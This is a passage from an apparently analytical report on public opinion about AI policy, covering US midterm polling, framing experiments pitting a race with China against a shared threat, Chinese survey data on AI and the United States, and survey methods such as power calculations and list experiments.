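The closest substitute is the America's New Majority Project poll, in which support for limits on American AI fell by about a quarter within one sitting. This fits Zaller's account well. The pollster raised the threat of China taking the lead, which many people hadn't been considering, and some of them then based their answers on it. That suggests many people were ambivalent, though most of those who first supported limits still did afterward.

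### AI against other issues

Gallup (2026) regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents aren't given a list, so they have to think of an issue themselves. In early 2026, AI wasn't among the ten most common answers, though 4 percent was enough to make the top ten. Those interviews took place before the summer's incidents.

AI looks more important when pollsters ask about it by name. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44 percent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84 percent for the economy and 57 percent for foreign policy. AI came eleventh of 16 issues, just behind abortion and gun policy. But voters could call as many issues very important as they liked, and adding up Pew's percentages shows that the average voter gave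 that rating to about eight of the 16. Democratic voters were more likely to give it to AI (54 percent) than Republican voters (34 percent).

Quinnipiac found that 71 percent of voters prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but this shows little about how much the issue affects their vote. A voter with that preference may still choose a candidate who opposes guardrails but promises cheaper petrol. Voters also disagree about which party to reward. In the same poll, 42 percent thought that Democrats would handle AI better, so at least 29 percent preferred a pro-guardrails candidate but did not think that Democrats would handle AI better. In July, 51 percent of adults had told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

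Senior congressional staff didn't expect AI to matter much to voters either. In April 2026, only 6 percent put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93 percent named inflation and the cost of living, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

### The November 2026 midterms

A political analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) expected AI to be "background music" in the campaign, making people more anxious about the economy without dominating the election. He thought voters would encounter it mainly through data centres and jobs.

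The exit polls broadly fit that forecast. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reports that 39 percent of voters in CNN's poll named the economy as their top concern and 32 percent named democracy, followed by immigration, health care, foreign policy and crime. The six shares add up to 100 percent, so AI apparently wasn't an option, and the poll can't show how many voters would have chosen it.

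CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. In the same exit poll, however, roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026).

Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres, including an outright ban on building them in Ohio. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) argues that the issue also affected votes for Congress. In its August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of local data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. This is suggestive, but people who already planned to vote Democratic may have adopted the party's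 opposition to data centres during the campaign.

AI did matter in the midterms, then, mostly because people didn't want data centers nearby. When the researchers asked opponents why, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Thirteen percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, which could include fear of losing control of AI. The researchers don't report China as a reason. A ban in Ohio may slow American AI whatever China does, but there is little basis for calling it a vote for unilateral restraint.

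### Vague opinions with a steady direction

Opinions can be vague and still lean consistently one way, as the example of a public with a $q$ of 0.7 shows. Americans' opinions on domestic AI policy seem to follow this pattern. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, 81 percent of voters in states with competitive Senate races and 81 percent in toss-up House districts preferred guardrails to no regulation, close to the 78 percent in its national survey. Even in 2023, when opinions were newer, 58 to 61 percent supported a pause on some AI research under each of YouGov's three wordings. Rethink Priorities found 51 percent for a pause and 25 percent against, even though it played down the number of technology leaders calling for one and mentioned that others disagreed. It also warned that such questions might be collecting "pseudo-opinions", because the subject was complicated and probably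 new to most respondents. It found that 72 percent worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life. A politician who supports safety rules can be fairly confident that most voters approve, even if few of them could describe the rules.

Opinions on China show much less sign of a steady direction. In the Balara report on the Fox News poll of December 2025, voters preferred careful development to a rapid advance by four to one, but Politico's respondents split when slowing down might mean falling behind. A clear majority supports coordination with other countries under one wording, but support only ties under another. In both cases the result depends on which consideration the pollster raises, as Zaller would expect.

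The exception is support for keeping technology from China, which stayed between 60 and 66 percent across five AI Policy Institute questions on export restrictions between 2024 and 2026. The institute wrote all five questions, so other pollsters might find less agreement. But on this evidence, Americans are more settled on denying China advanced AI than on whether to make a deal with China.

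## Experiments that present AI as a common threat or as a race

A survey experiment varies only the text people read, so it can show how much a mention of China changes their answers. Comparing polls can't show this because polls also differ in date, sample and other wording.

Let $Y_i(1)$ be the answer person $i$ would give after reading a text and $Y_i(0)$ the answer the same person would give without it. Nobody can observe both, so nobody can know what the text did to that person. But random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including things no pollster would think to measure, such as who watched a report on Chinese drones last night. The difference between the groups' average answers therefore estimates the average effect:

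$$E[Y \mid \text{text}] - E[Y \mid \text{no text}] = E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$$

These experiments estimate the effect of a whole text relative to what the comparison group read. If a paragraph on runaway AI ends with a quotation from a billionaire, the estimate includes the effect of readers' opinions of the billionaire. If the comparison group also read about a race with China, the experiment can't measure the effect of reading about a race. Both problems affect the experiment that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran in 2018.

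### What Zhang and Dafoe tested

*American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports on a survey of 2,000 American adults that YouGov conducted from 6 to 14 June 2018 for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University. Zhang and Dafoe pre-registered their analysis by filing a plan before they looked at the data, which makes it harder to search for a publishable result afterwards.

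The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* gives the full texts. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. The 510 people in the control group read nothing more. The others also read one of three short texts:

- **Nationalism (505 people).** Some military and industry leaders want the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a National Security Council official compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.
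- **War risks (493 people).** To stay ahead, both countries may rush to deploy military AI that they can't fully understand or control, and an accident could escalate to nuclear weapons. Elon Musk warns that competition for AI superiority is the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity (492 people).** The paragraph about accidents is the same, word for word, but the physicist Stephen Hawking replaces Musk. He warns that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, then adds that researchers who manage it properly can create AI for the good of the world.

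Respondents then rated two statements, in random order, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. This second statement gave joint research and common safety standards as examples of cooperation, but didn't mention verification or what would happen if China cheated.

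The table gives the share of each group that agreed and an average score, calculated from the published answers, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

| Text | Agree: more military AI | Average score | Agree: cooperate with China | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 0.61 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Nationalism | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.46 |
| War risks | 46% | 0.45 | 50% | 0.61 |
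| Common humanity | 50% | 0.60 | 51% | 0.60 |

The texts changed opinions very little. The nationalism text was a call for more investment in AI, but its readers were, if anything, slightly less supportive of military investment than the control group. The common-humanity text made almost no difference to agreement with either statement. Zhang and Dafoe found a statistically significant effect only for the war-risks text, which changed support for military investment but didn't measurably raise support for cooperation.

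### What the 27 percent means

In the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the war-risks text lowered agreement with military investment by about 3 percentage points. The paper reports that agreement decreased "by 27%" without giving a unit, so a reader could easily take this as a fall of 27 percentage points, from 49 percent to 22.

The 27 percent appears to be a relative fall in the average score. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*, the researchers replaced each "don't know" with the average answer across all four groups. Doing the same with the published answers gives 0.61 for the control group and 0.45 for the war-risks group, a fall of 27 percent. The percentage is large because the control group's average was near zero on this scale. If the researchers had numbered the answers from 1 to 5, the same change would have been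 a fall of less than 5 percent. The full report's summary describes the effect better, saying that the text "slightly decreases" support.

Even this slight decrease is uncertain. If the groups were simple random samples, the difference of 0.17 (before rounding) would have a margin of error of about 0.14, and weighting makes the true margin somewhat larger. The experiment also made six comparisons, testing three texts against the control group on two statements. Even if none of the texts had any effect, the chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5 percent test would be roughly one in four. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, the researchers guarded against this elsewhere in the survey with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. On these rough figures, the war-risks result would fail that stricter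 test.

### Musk and Hawking

Even if the effect was real, the paragraph about accidents can't have produced it alone, because the common-humanity group read the same paragraph and showed little effect. The texts the two groups read differed only in the closing quotation, and the groups' average scores on military investment differed by 0.16, slightly more than chance would usually produce.

Musk's quotation may have worked because it was about the race. Someone told that competition itself could start a world war has a direct reason not to compete harder. Hawking's quotation was about AI as a danger to civilisation, which is closer to the shared-threat view, but it ended hopefully, and a reader could conclude that America should both invest and be careful. Or people may have trusted Musk more on technology in 2018. One experiment with one text per message can't separate these explanations.

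A better design breaks the text into parts. *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2026) describes an experiment by Fong and Grimmer (2023) on whether the United States should support the protesters in Hong Kong. They wrote many arguments, about human rights, earlier American commitments and geopolitical threats, and gave each respondent a random combination. About 2,000 people took part in December 2019 and about as many in October 2020. Because each argument appears alongside many different others, researchers can estimate its effect separately from theirs. Applied to AI, the same method could show the accident paragraph to some people with Musk, to some with Hawking and to some with no public figure.

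Zhang and Dafoe's control group also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment had no group without the race framing. The small effect of the nationalism text therefore shows only that more talk of a race added little to the first mention.

We also can't learn much from the experiment about how the texts affect people who read them carefully. Half of the respondents finished the survey in 13 minutes or less, and some presumably skimmed. If only half of all respondents read their text properly and the rest ignored it, the effect on those who read it would be about twice the published one.

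The answers to the two statements are more informative than the changes in them. Their correlation across all respondents was −0.05, so support for more military AI barely predicted support for cooperating with China. The report also gives the share of cooperation supporters who favoured the investment as 29 percent, which is hard to reconcile with that correlation, since the share would be near 48 percent if the answers were unrelated. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that campaigners would have to explain the trade-off, and suggested testing longer pieces or videos arguing that military investment makes cooperation less likely. The correlation was −0.12 in the war-risks group, compared with −0.06 in the control group. They took this as a sign that readers had begun to see a conflict between the two policies, but with about 500 people per group the difference could easily be chance.

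### A question asked twice

*Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (America's New Majority Project, 2024) reports a poll in which support for fast AI development rose from 19 to 33 percent after respondents had considered China. This was a much bigger shift than any of Zhang and Dafoe's texts produced. The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates and Gingrich360, the company of the former Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich, surveyed 2,000 registered voters online between 11 and 14 May 2024.

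Respondents first chose between policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" and policies that limit its development. They then read that slowing AI in the United States could make China and the Chinese Communist Party the world leader. Asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety, 36 percent chose rapid development at home and 43 percent chose China leading. If the slides follow the order of the questionnaire, the next question was about trusting the party to keep an agreement. The survey then repeated the first question, beginning with the word "Now".

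A shift of 14 points among 2,000 people is far too big to be chance, but its cause is unclear. Nobody answered the question a second time *without* the China questions in between, so there is no estimate of $Y_i(0)$ at that moment. Some people may have changed their answer because the word "Now" implied that they should. Others may have been swayed by the China questions but kept their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent, in which case the 14 points would be too low. A control group that answered two unrelated questions in between would have seen the same word and had a similar interruption.

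The results by age offer a partial substitute. Members of Generation Z, the youngest voters, were the least likely to call Chinese leadership the greater risk (23 percent), and their support for fast development barely rose, from 34 to 35 percent. Among baby boomers and older voters, 49 percent thought China the greater risk, and support for speed rose from 14 to 30 percent. If the word "Now" alone had caused the increase, support should have risen among younger voters too. This suggests that the thought of China leading did matter, although the sample included only about 300 voters under 30, and their support had less room to rise because more of them favoured speed to begin with.

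America's New Majority Project could have tested this properly with the same sample by asking each person the development question only once, half of them before the China questions and half after. In its summary, the group advises that the threat of China leading "can soften support for restrictions", which is probably true when the question leaves out any opposing argument. The 14 points don't prove that race framing is stronger than common-threat framing, because the poll didn't test common-threat framing.

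### How many people an experiment needs

An experiment's power is the chance that it will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually want at least 80 percent. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is about evenly divided, the number of people needed in each group to detect a difference of $\delta$ is roughly

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{3.92}{\delta^2}$$

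where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent test and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. A difference of 14 points requires 200 people per group, and one of 5 points requires about 1,570. Zhang and Dafoe, with about 500 per group, could reliably detect a difference of 9 points in the share agreeing. Their texts could have had real effects of 3 or 4 points that the experiment would usually miss, so "no effect" is too strong a reading of the common-humanity result.

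An experiment with 20 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 44 points or more. That is larger than the gap between Democrats and Republicans on most questions about AI, and reading one paragraph is unlikely to change people's answers that much.

The forum post *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports one of several small experiments. In it, 42 people from a chat channel for readers of the forum LessWrong estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China in the next 100 years. About half of them first imagined being president while China handed its military to a rapidly self-improving AI, and had to decide whether to order a strike. Their average estimate was 28 percent for mutual inspections of AI laboratories, against 23 percent in the control group, and 19 percent for a robust joint pause, against 13 percent.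 Their averages for the other two kinds of cooperation were also higher, by 7 and 9 points. A test combining all four differences gave a p-value of 0.040.

Estimated chances vary less than yes-or-no answers, so the 44-point figure somewhat overstates the difference needed here. But if individual estimates typically lie 25 points from the average, an experiment of this size still needs a difference of about 22 points on any one question. The combined test helps only if the four answers add separate information, and someone who is optimistic about inspections is probably optimistic about a pause as well. The outcome also measures what people expect, not what they support. A person can think a pause more likely because the world looks more frightening, and still dislike it. Of those who read the scenario, 38 percent ordered the strike.

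Two similar later experiments, with 39 and 40 Americans, found no significant change in attitudes to international cooperation, even though one used a text about a very similar presidential crisis. These results don't refute the first, because all three experiments were too small to be conclusive. In the later two, agreement that no single country should control superintelligent AI also already averaged above 6 on a 7-point scale, so a text could hardly have raised it.

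Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 20 people per group, a difference between two percentages must be about 31 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 5 points, every significant result will be at least six times the true size or in the wrong direction.

Recent experiments on other questions about AI are much bigger. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) tested how people react when campaigners use AI, with 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain. The researchers set that number beforehand with a power calculation. The design crossed two factors to make four conditions, with about 450 people per condition in each country. Each factor's overall effect was therefore measured by comparing 900 people with 900, enough to detect differences of about 7 points. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial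 Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's effects on the environment. A test of common-threat against race framing on that scale would be affordable. It would improve on the 2018 experiment if its control group read nothing about an arms race.

### Race messages in China and on trade

Experiments on related subjects give some idea of how people respond to a race message, though none measures support for mutual restraint on AI. Cheng (2026) describes a pre-registered experiment in which signals of a technological threat to the nation lowered people's positive feelings towards a foreign AI system. His analysis of social media posts found a similar pattern, in which stories of victimhood about a sanctioned domestic hardware company influenced judgments of the foreign AI.

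*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* describes an experiment that reminded randomly chosen Chinese internet users of the technological conflict with the United States, including competition in AI. The reminder made them more willing to share personal data. People who feel that their country is in a contest may accept burdens for its sake that they would otherwise resist, and these could include the risks of fast AI development.

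The same message may also affect the two countries differently. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2024), in *Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation*, ran parallel experiments in China and the United States on how the possibility of China overtaking America affects attitudes to freer trade between them. Their results supported the expectation that citizens of the rising power favour such cooperation more than citizens of the declining one. The reasoning is that the rising power expects to write the rules later.

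An agreement on AI might not follow the trade pattern. A country that is catching up has reason to resist limits that would preserve its rival's lead, whereas freer trade may help it close the gap. But the experiments give a reason to test messages on both publics, because a text that makes Americans more willing to accept limits does little for a treaty if it makes Chinese readers suspect a trick.

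### One text against years of messages

These experiments test the effect of reading a text once, but participants, including those in the control group, have been hearing about AI and China for years. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 53 percent of respondents asked about China rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46 percent of those asked about the United States said the same of American research. Pew Research Center found the same lean towards China in June 2026. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents politicians of both parties using the language of a race, and argues that fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against regulation. A race framing might therefore show little effect in an experiment because it had already persuaded most of the people it could, so a small effect wouldn't show that the framing never worked.

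Nor can an experiment that ends after ten minutes reveal how effects build up. Suppose that reading a text adds 3 points to support for a policy, that people meet the same message every week, and that a share $s$ of its effect survives from each week to the next. The total effect eventually settles at

$$\frac{3}{1 - s}$$

The message's long-run effect is 3.3 points if a tenth of the effect survives, and 30 points if nine-tenths does. These numbers are invented, and real effects can't keep adding up so neatly, but the same experimental result fits both. To estimate $s$, the share that survives, researchers have to question the same people again weeks later, without showing them the text a second time.

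People also hear the opposing message, as when Trump rejected the company heads' call for a slowdown. If the two messages are equally strong and common, their effects could cancel out in the polls even though each would work well on its own. An experiment that uses an unsigned paragraph also can't show whether people weigh party leaders' messages differently from scientists'.

Outside experiments, people also choose much of what they see. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of how TikTok shapes American perceptions of China, estimated the effect of influencers' videos on support for US-China security cooperation at 0.26 under forced exposure and 0.09 under free exposure. Survey experiments on AI use forced exposure almost by definition, since they show respondents the text as part of the survey.

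Studies that expose people to arguments for longer tend to lack random assignment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, at a talk by Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a discussion. The audience heard far more argument than a paragraph can hold, but they had chosen to come. The survey had no comparison group of people who wanted to attend but were randomly excluded, which a ticket lottery would have created.

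## What the Chinese public thinks

Mutual restraint on AI depends on China as well as the United States, so it matters whether ordinary Chinese people fear AI, the United States, or both. Pollsters have asked them far fewer questions about this than they have asked Americans. Few if any have asked whether China should accept limits on AI that the United States would also accept. Most existing surveys cover fear of AI, views of the United States and support for cooperation in separate questions, often put to different people.

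### AI among the threats to China

One survey, *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, covers both AI and the rivalry with the United States. It draws on about 2,000 valid responses collected online in July and September 2025, with quotas for gender, age, region and urban or rural residence. The centre isn't a neutral sponsor, because one of its stated aims is to explain China's policy positions to the world. Respondents rated how threatening 17 security challenges were to China, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The table gives the ratings for seven of them.

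| Threat to China | Rank of 17 | Average score | High or very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic competition with the United States | 1 | 3.60 | 58% |
| International financial or economic crisis | 2 | 3.30 | 45% |
| Technological blockade and decoupling | 3 | 3.28 | 43% |
| Taiwan Strait situation | 4 | 3.23 | 42% |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 7 | 3.05 | 34% |
| Uncontrolled general AI and super AI | 13 | 2.86 | 29% |
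| Nuclear war | 16 | 2.66 | 24% |

(The percentages in each published row add up to 102.6, apparently because the researchers divided by too small a total. The last column corrects for this.)

Uncontrolled AI ranked thirteenth of 17 threats, but the ranking understates how much people fear it, because all 17 averages lie within one point of each other. Nearly three in ten respondents called it a high threat, more than said the same of nuclear war, and 37 percent called it a low one. A low rating is hard to interpret, because someone might give it while thinking that uncontrolled AI would be a catastrophe but will never exist.

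Rivalry still worried people more, with twice as many respondents giving a high rating to competition with the United States as to uncontrolled AI. Those who worried about a technological blockade, the third-ranked threat, feared that China would be denied technology. The centre hasn't published how many people feared both uncontrolled AI and American competition.

### The United States as a threat and a partner

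The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American think tank, and the Carter Center, a non-profit founded by former president Jimmy Carter, commissioned a telephone survey of 1,002 adults in mainland China between 25 April and 16 June 2025. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* that the two threats respondents ranked highest both involved the United States. Fifty-seven percent called a possible conflict over Taiwan a major threat to China, and 55 percent said the same of American economic competition. Only 17 percent saw the United States as a friend. But 61 percent wanted Beijing to combine friendly cooperation with limiting American power, while 23 percent wanted mainly cooperation and 15 percent wanted mainly to limit American power.

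These answers became more favourable to the United States after 12 May, when the two governments announced a tentative trade deal while interviewers were still calling. The share who saw the United States as a friend rose from 13 to 20 percent, and the share who wanted mainly friendly cooperation rose from 18 to 28 percent. The overall results imply that roughly half of the interviews came before the announcement. If so, the margins of error for the two changes are about 6 and 7 points, so the first change is only just larger than chance would usually produce.

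Support for cooperation also varied with which country people thought had the stronger economy. Among those who said the United States, 32 percent wanted mainly friendly cooperation. Among those who said China, 25 percent wanted to limit American power, compared with 15 percent overall. If people think about AI in the same way, a Chinese public that believed China was winning would be less interested in a deal. Many Chinese people already have large ambitions for their country. *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*, the Chicago Council's comparison of the two publics, found that 41 percent of Chinese respondents wanted China to be dominant in the world and 48 percent wanted it to share leadership, while 66 percent of Americans preferred shared leadership.

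Most Chinese people also suspect American motives. In the Tsinghua centre's survey, 79 percent thought that the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise, while 13 percent thought it wanted healthy competition. The Carter Center (2025) cites a figure of 88 percent from the Tsinghua centre's earlier polling, but the drop to 79 percent isn't good evidence that suspicion has eased. The 2025 figure appears to combine four groups of respondents, three of which read news reports about trade before they answered questions on the United States. Average ratings of the country ranged from 35 out of 100 after negative reports to 50 after neutral ones, compared with 41 among people who read nothing.

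People who believe that Washington wants to hold China back have reason to distrust any American proposal to limit AI, even a sincere one. China Daily, a state newspaper, encouraged that suspicion in September 2026. It called the American company heads' appeal for a slowdown a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports. The Tsinghua and Chicago Council interviews took place at least a year earlier.

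People can distrust the United States and still want to cooperate with it. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) describes a Carter Center and Emory University survey of 2,506 adults from a Chinese company's online panel, conducted between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026. Seventy-three percent agreed that the United States threatened China's national security, up from 61 percent in a pilot that summer. Yet 75 percent thought the two countries had common interests in trade, 71 percent in global security and 68 percent in technological innovation. At least 41 percent therefore saw the United States as a threat and also thought it had a common interest with China in innovation. That interest could be joint research or being able to buy American chips again.

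### Cooperation without much fear of AI

An early survey asked the same people about AI's dangers and about cooperation with the United States. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, report the answers of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China, in April 2024. The students ranked misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with those of people) last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Only 17 percent were worried that AI could threaten the human race, while 64 percent weren't. But 60.7 percent disagreed that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 26 percent agreed. (The article's opening summary misprints the 60.7 as 7.)

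Even if every student who worried about humanity's survival was among the 60.7 percent who thought cooperation was necessary, at least seven in ten of that group, or 43 percent of the sample, didn't have that worry. They may have had other dangers in mind, since the students ranked surveillance and loss of privacy as the top risks of AI. The wording probably didn't inflate the result, because people who agree with whatever statement they read would have been counted as thinking cooperation unnecessary. However, some of those who disagreed with the statement may have thought that AI would be unsafe with or without cooperation.

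Students who thought cooperation necessary did not always want restraint. When Corvino and Li asked about a worldwide pause of at least six months on large-scale AI systems, 35 percent of the students were in favour and 43 percent against. So at least four in ten of those who thought cooperation necessary didn't support the pause. Corvino and Li also cite a Chinese survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, in which 27 percent supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model in 2023) and 91 percent supported mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for large AI models used in social services. In 2026, Americans similarly preferred rules to a ban.

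Newer surveys don't repeat the students' question about cooperation, but they give some idea of why Chinese people want to cooperate with the United States. The Tsinghua centre asked how much room there was for cooperation in various fields. Trade came first, at 3.31 out of 5, followed by people-to-people exchanges, international security and technological innovation. Climate change and public health scored lower. Zeller and colleagues likewise found that fewer people saw a common interest in public health (53 percent) than in innovation. People seem to be thinking more about what China could gain than about shared danger. If danger were their main reason for wanting to cooperate, disease and climate change should have come nearer the top.

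That is consistent with the students' answers, but it doesn't show that the public wants to cooperate on AI safety. Some evidence suggests otherwise. For example, Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred national AI rules. A person can want more trade and joint research with Americans and still think China should write its own rules for AI.

Weapons may be a more promising subject for common limits. *Beyond Killer Robots* found that people in all nine countries, including China and the United States, gave less support to AI that kills without human control than to any of the other five military uses.

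### Enthusiasm and worry

In a March and April 2026 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, 85 percent of Chinese respondents and 38 percent of American ones thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysians upbeat on AI's daily benefits* (2026). In the same survey, 83 percent of the Chinese respondents and 33 percent of the Americans were excited by such products. The gap on benefits was about as wide before ChatGPT's release. In the 2022 Ipsos results that Corvino and Li cite, 78 percent in China and 35 percent in the United States saw more benefits than drawbacks.

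It is less clear that Chinese people are less *worried*. Corvino and Li asked the students how much they worry in daily life about AI's effects, copying the question word for word from Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey of American adults. Forty-nine percent of the students worried little or not at all, compared with 72 percent of the Americans a year earlier. But a fifth of the students were neutral or uncertain, and students at elite universities aren't typical of China. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans an almost identical question about causes of extinction, they also ranked AI last.

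Reports about jobs conflict even more. Researchers at University College London described Chinese attitudes to AI as "strikingly positive" in May 2026, with under 10 percent worried about jobs. But ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* cites a survey of more than 3,000 Chinese internet users by the technology company Tencent's research institute. Nearly 80 percent of them worried that AI would devalue their professional skills. People may expect their skills to lose value without expecting to lose their jobs, but a gap of about 70 points makes it unwise to rely on either figure alone.

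In *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, Qian argues that optimism and fear can look identical from outside. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million Chinese workers had lost state-sector jobs in the government's market reforms. Qian says people learned from such upheavals that only one response to disruption was permitted, and that outsiders often mistake this response for enthusiasm. Someone who takes an AI course every evening because he is terrified of dismissal would look like an enthusiast in a survey of AI use.

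Trust in government may also keep worry down. *Zakaj Kitajsko manj skrbi distopija umetne inteligence kot ZDA?*, a Slovene news report based on CNN's coverage, cites a survey by the consultancy Edelman in which 86 percent of Chinese respondents trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39 percent of Americans. A business student in Beijing told CNN that the government was fully capable of managing AI's risks. He might tell a pollster that he isn't worried even if he accepts that an uncontrolled system would be disastrous. If many people think like him, low worry in China partly reflects confidence in the government.

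### Who answers, and what pollsters can ask

Most of these surveys reached people online. Ipsos warns that its samples in Malaysia and several other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and China is probably one of those countries. This could exaggerate Chinese enthusiasm, but it's unlikely to account for all of it. Suppose the sample represents only 60 percent of Chinese adults, and the other 40 percent feel about AI exactly as Americans do. The share who see more benefits than drawbacks would then be

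$$0.6 \times 85 + 0.4 \times 38 \approx 66 \text{ percent}$$

which is still 28 points above the American figure. Quotas such as Tsinghua's reduce the problem by including enough rural people, although a farmer who fills in online surveys may have more in common with city dwellers than his neighbours do.

Telephone polls can reach people who don't use the internet much. NORC, the research institute that ran the Chicago Council survey, explains in *What Chinese Citizens Really Think About Their Country's Global Role* (2025) that getting official approval was too complicated, so its interviewers called from outside China. They dialled mobile numbers at random and completed about one interview for every 92 numbers in the sample. NORC says people interested in public affairs were probably more willing to take part. Those people were also more likely to call Taiwan and American economic competition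 major threats, so the true figures may be somewhat below the reported 57 and 55 percent.

A polling firm in China would take a serious risk by asking whether the Communist Party would cheat on an AI treaty, a question America's New Majority Project has asked Americans. Asking whether Washington would cheat should be much safer, and the answers would show how much distrust reduces Chinese support for a deal. Few if any pollsters have published answers to that question.

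The limits on questions also make some answers hard to interpret. Eighty-five percent of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. They may have been worried about AI, or nearly as many might have wanted the government to regulate a technology that didn't worry them. To find out, researchers would have to ask about several other technologies and see whether support for regulating AI was unusually high.

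Even when pollsters can ask a question, respondents may misstate their views because of social pressure, a practice the economist Timur Kuran named preference falsification. The students gave their WeChat IDs to be paid, and most Chinese people use WeChat under their real identities. Corvino and Li point out that the strong support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States matched the government's preferences. The same concern applies to optimism about AI, which Beijing promotes as a source of national strength. If people are adjusting their answers to fit the official line, surveys will overstate enthusiasm for AI and support for cooperation, and understate fear.

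### Estimating hidden opinion with a list

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a view without requiring anyone to admit it. Suppose researchers want to know how many Chinese adults agree with the statement "The government could lose control of advanced AI." They randomly divide 2,000 people into two groups of 1,000. The first group reads four harmless statements, such as "I enjoy cooking" and "I use AI at work", and each person reports only *how many* they agree with. The second group does the same with those four statements plus the sensitive one.

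If the first group agrees with 2.10 statements on average and the second with 2.45, the difference is an estimate of the share who agree with the sensitive statement:

$$\hat{p} = 2.45 - 2.10 = 0.35$$

On this estimate, about 35 percent agree with the sensitive statement. A woman in the second group who answers "three" hasn't revealed whether she agrees with it, because nobody can tell which three statements she meant. If the researchers ask another 1,000 people directly about the sensitive statement and only 20 percent agree, about 15 percent of the public seem to be hiding their view.

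This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If people's counts typically differ from the average by about one statement, the margin of error with 1,000 people in each group is $1.96\sqrt{1/1000 + 1/1000}$, or about 9 points, compared with about 3 points for a direct question to 1,000 people. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 8,500 people in each group. The method also fails to protect anyone who agrees with all five statements, since answering "five" reveals that they agree with the sensitive one. Researchers therefore choose the harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them. Some respondents will still notice the sensitive statement and give a lower number to be safe, which makes the estimate too low.

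In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method to measure support for the Communist Party. When asked directly, more than 90 percent of respondents expressed support, but the list experiments produced estimates of between 50 and 70 percent. The gap is probably smaller for AI, because denying enthusiasm for AI is much safer than denying support for the party. Few if any researchers have published a list experiment that measures it. But Edelman's question about trust in the government, which 86 percent said they had, is much closer to the question about the party. If much of that trust is feigned, confidence in the government explains less of China's apparent calm about AI, and some of that calm may be feigned too.

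## What publics in other countries think

More than three-quarters of the world's people live outside the United States and China, in countries with little prospect of building the most advanced AI first. They might see AI as a danger to everyone, as a contest between those two countries that won't affect their lives, or as a contest that will. Pollsters could distinguish the last two views by asking people how much they would mind if China led and how much they would mind if the United States did. Few if any cross-national polls have asked this, so the evidence is indirect.

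### Who people think is ahead

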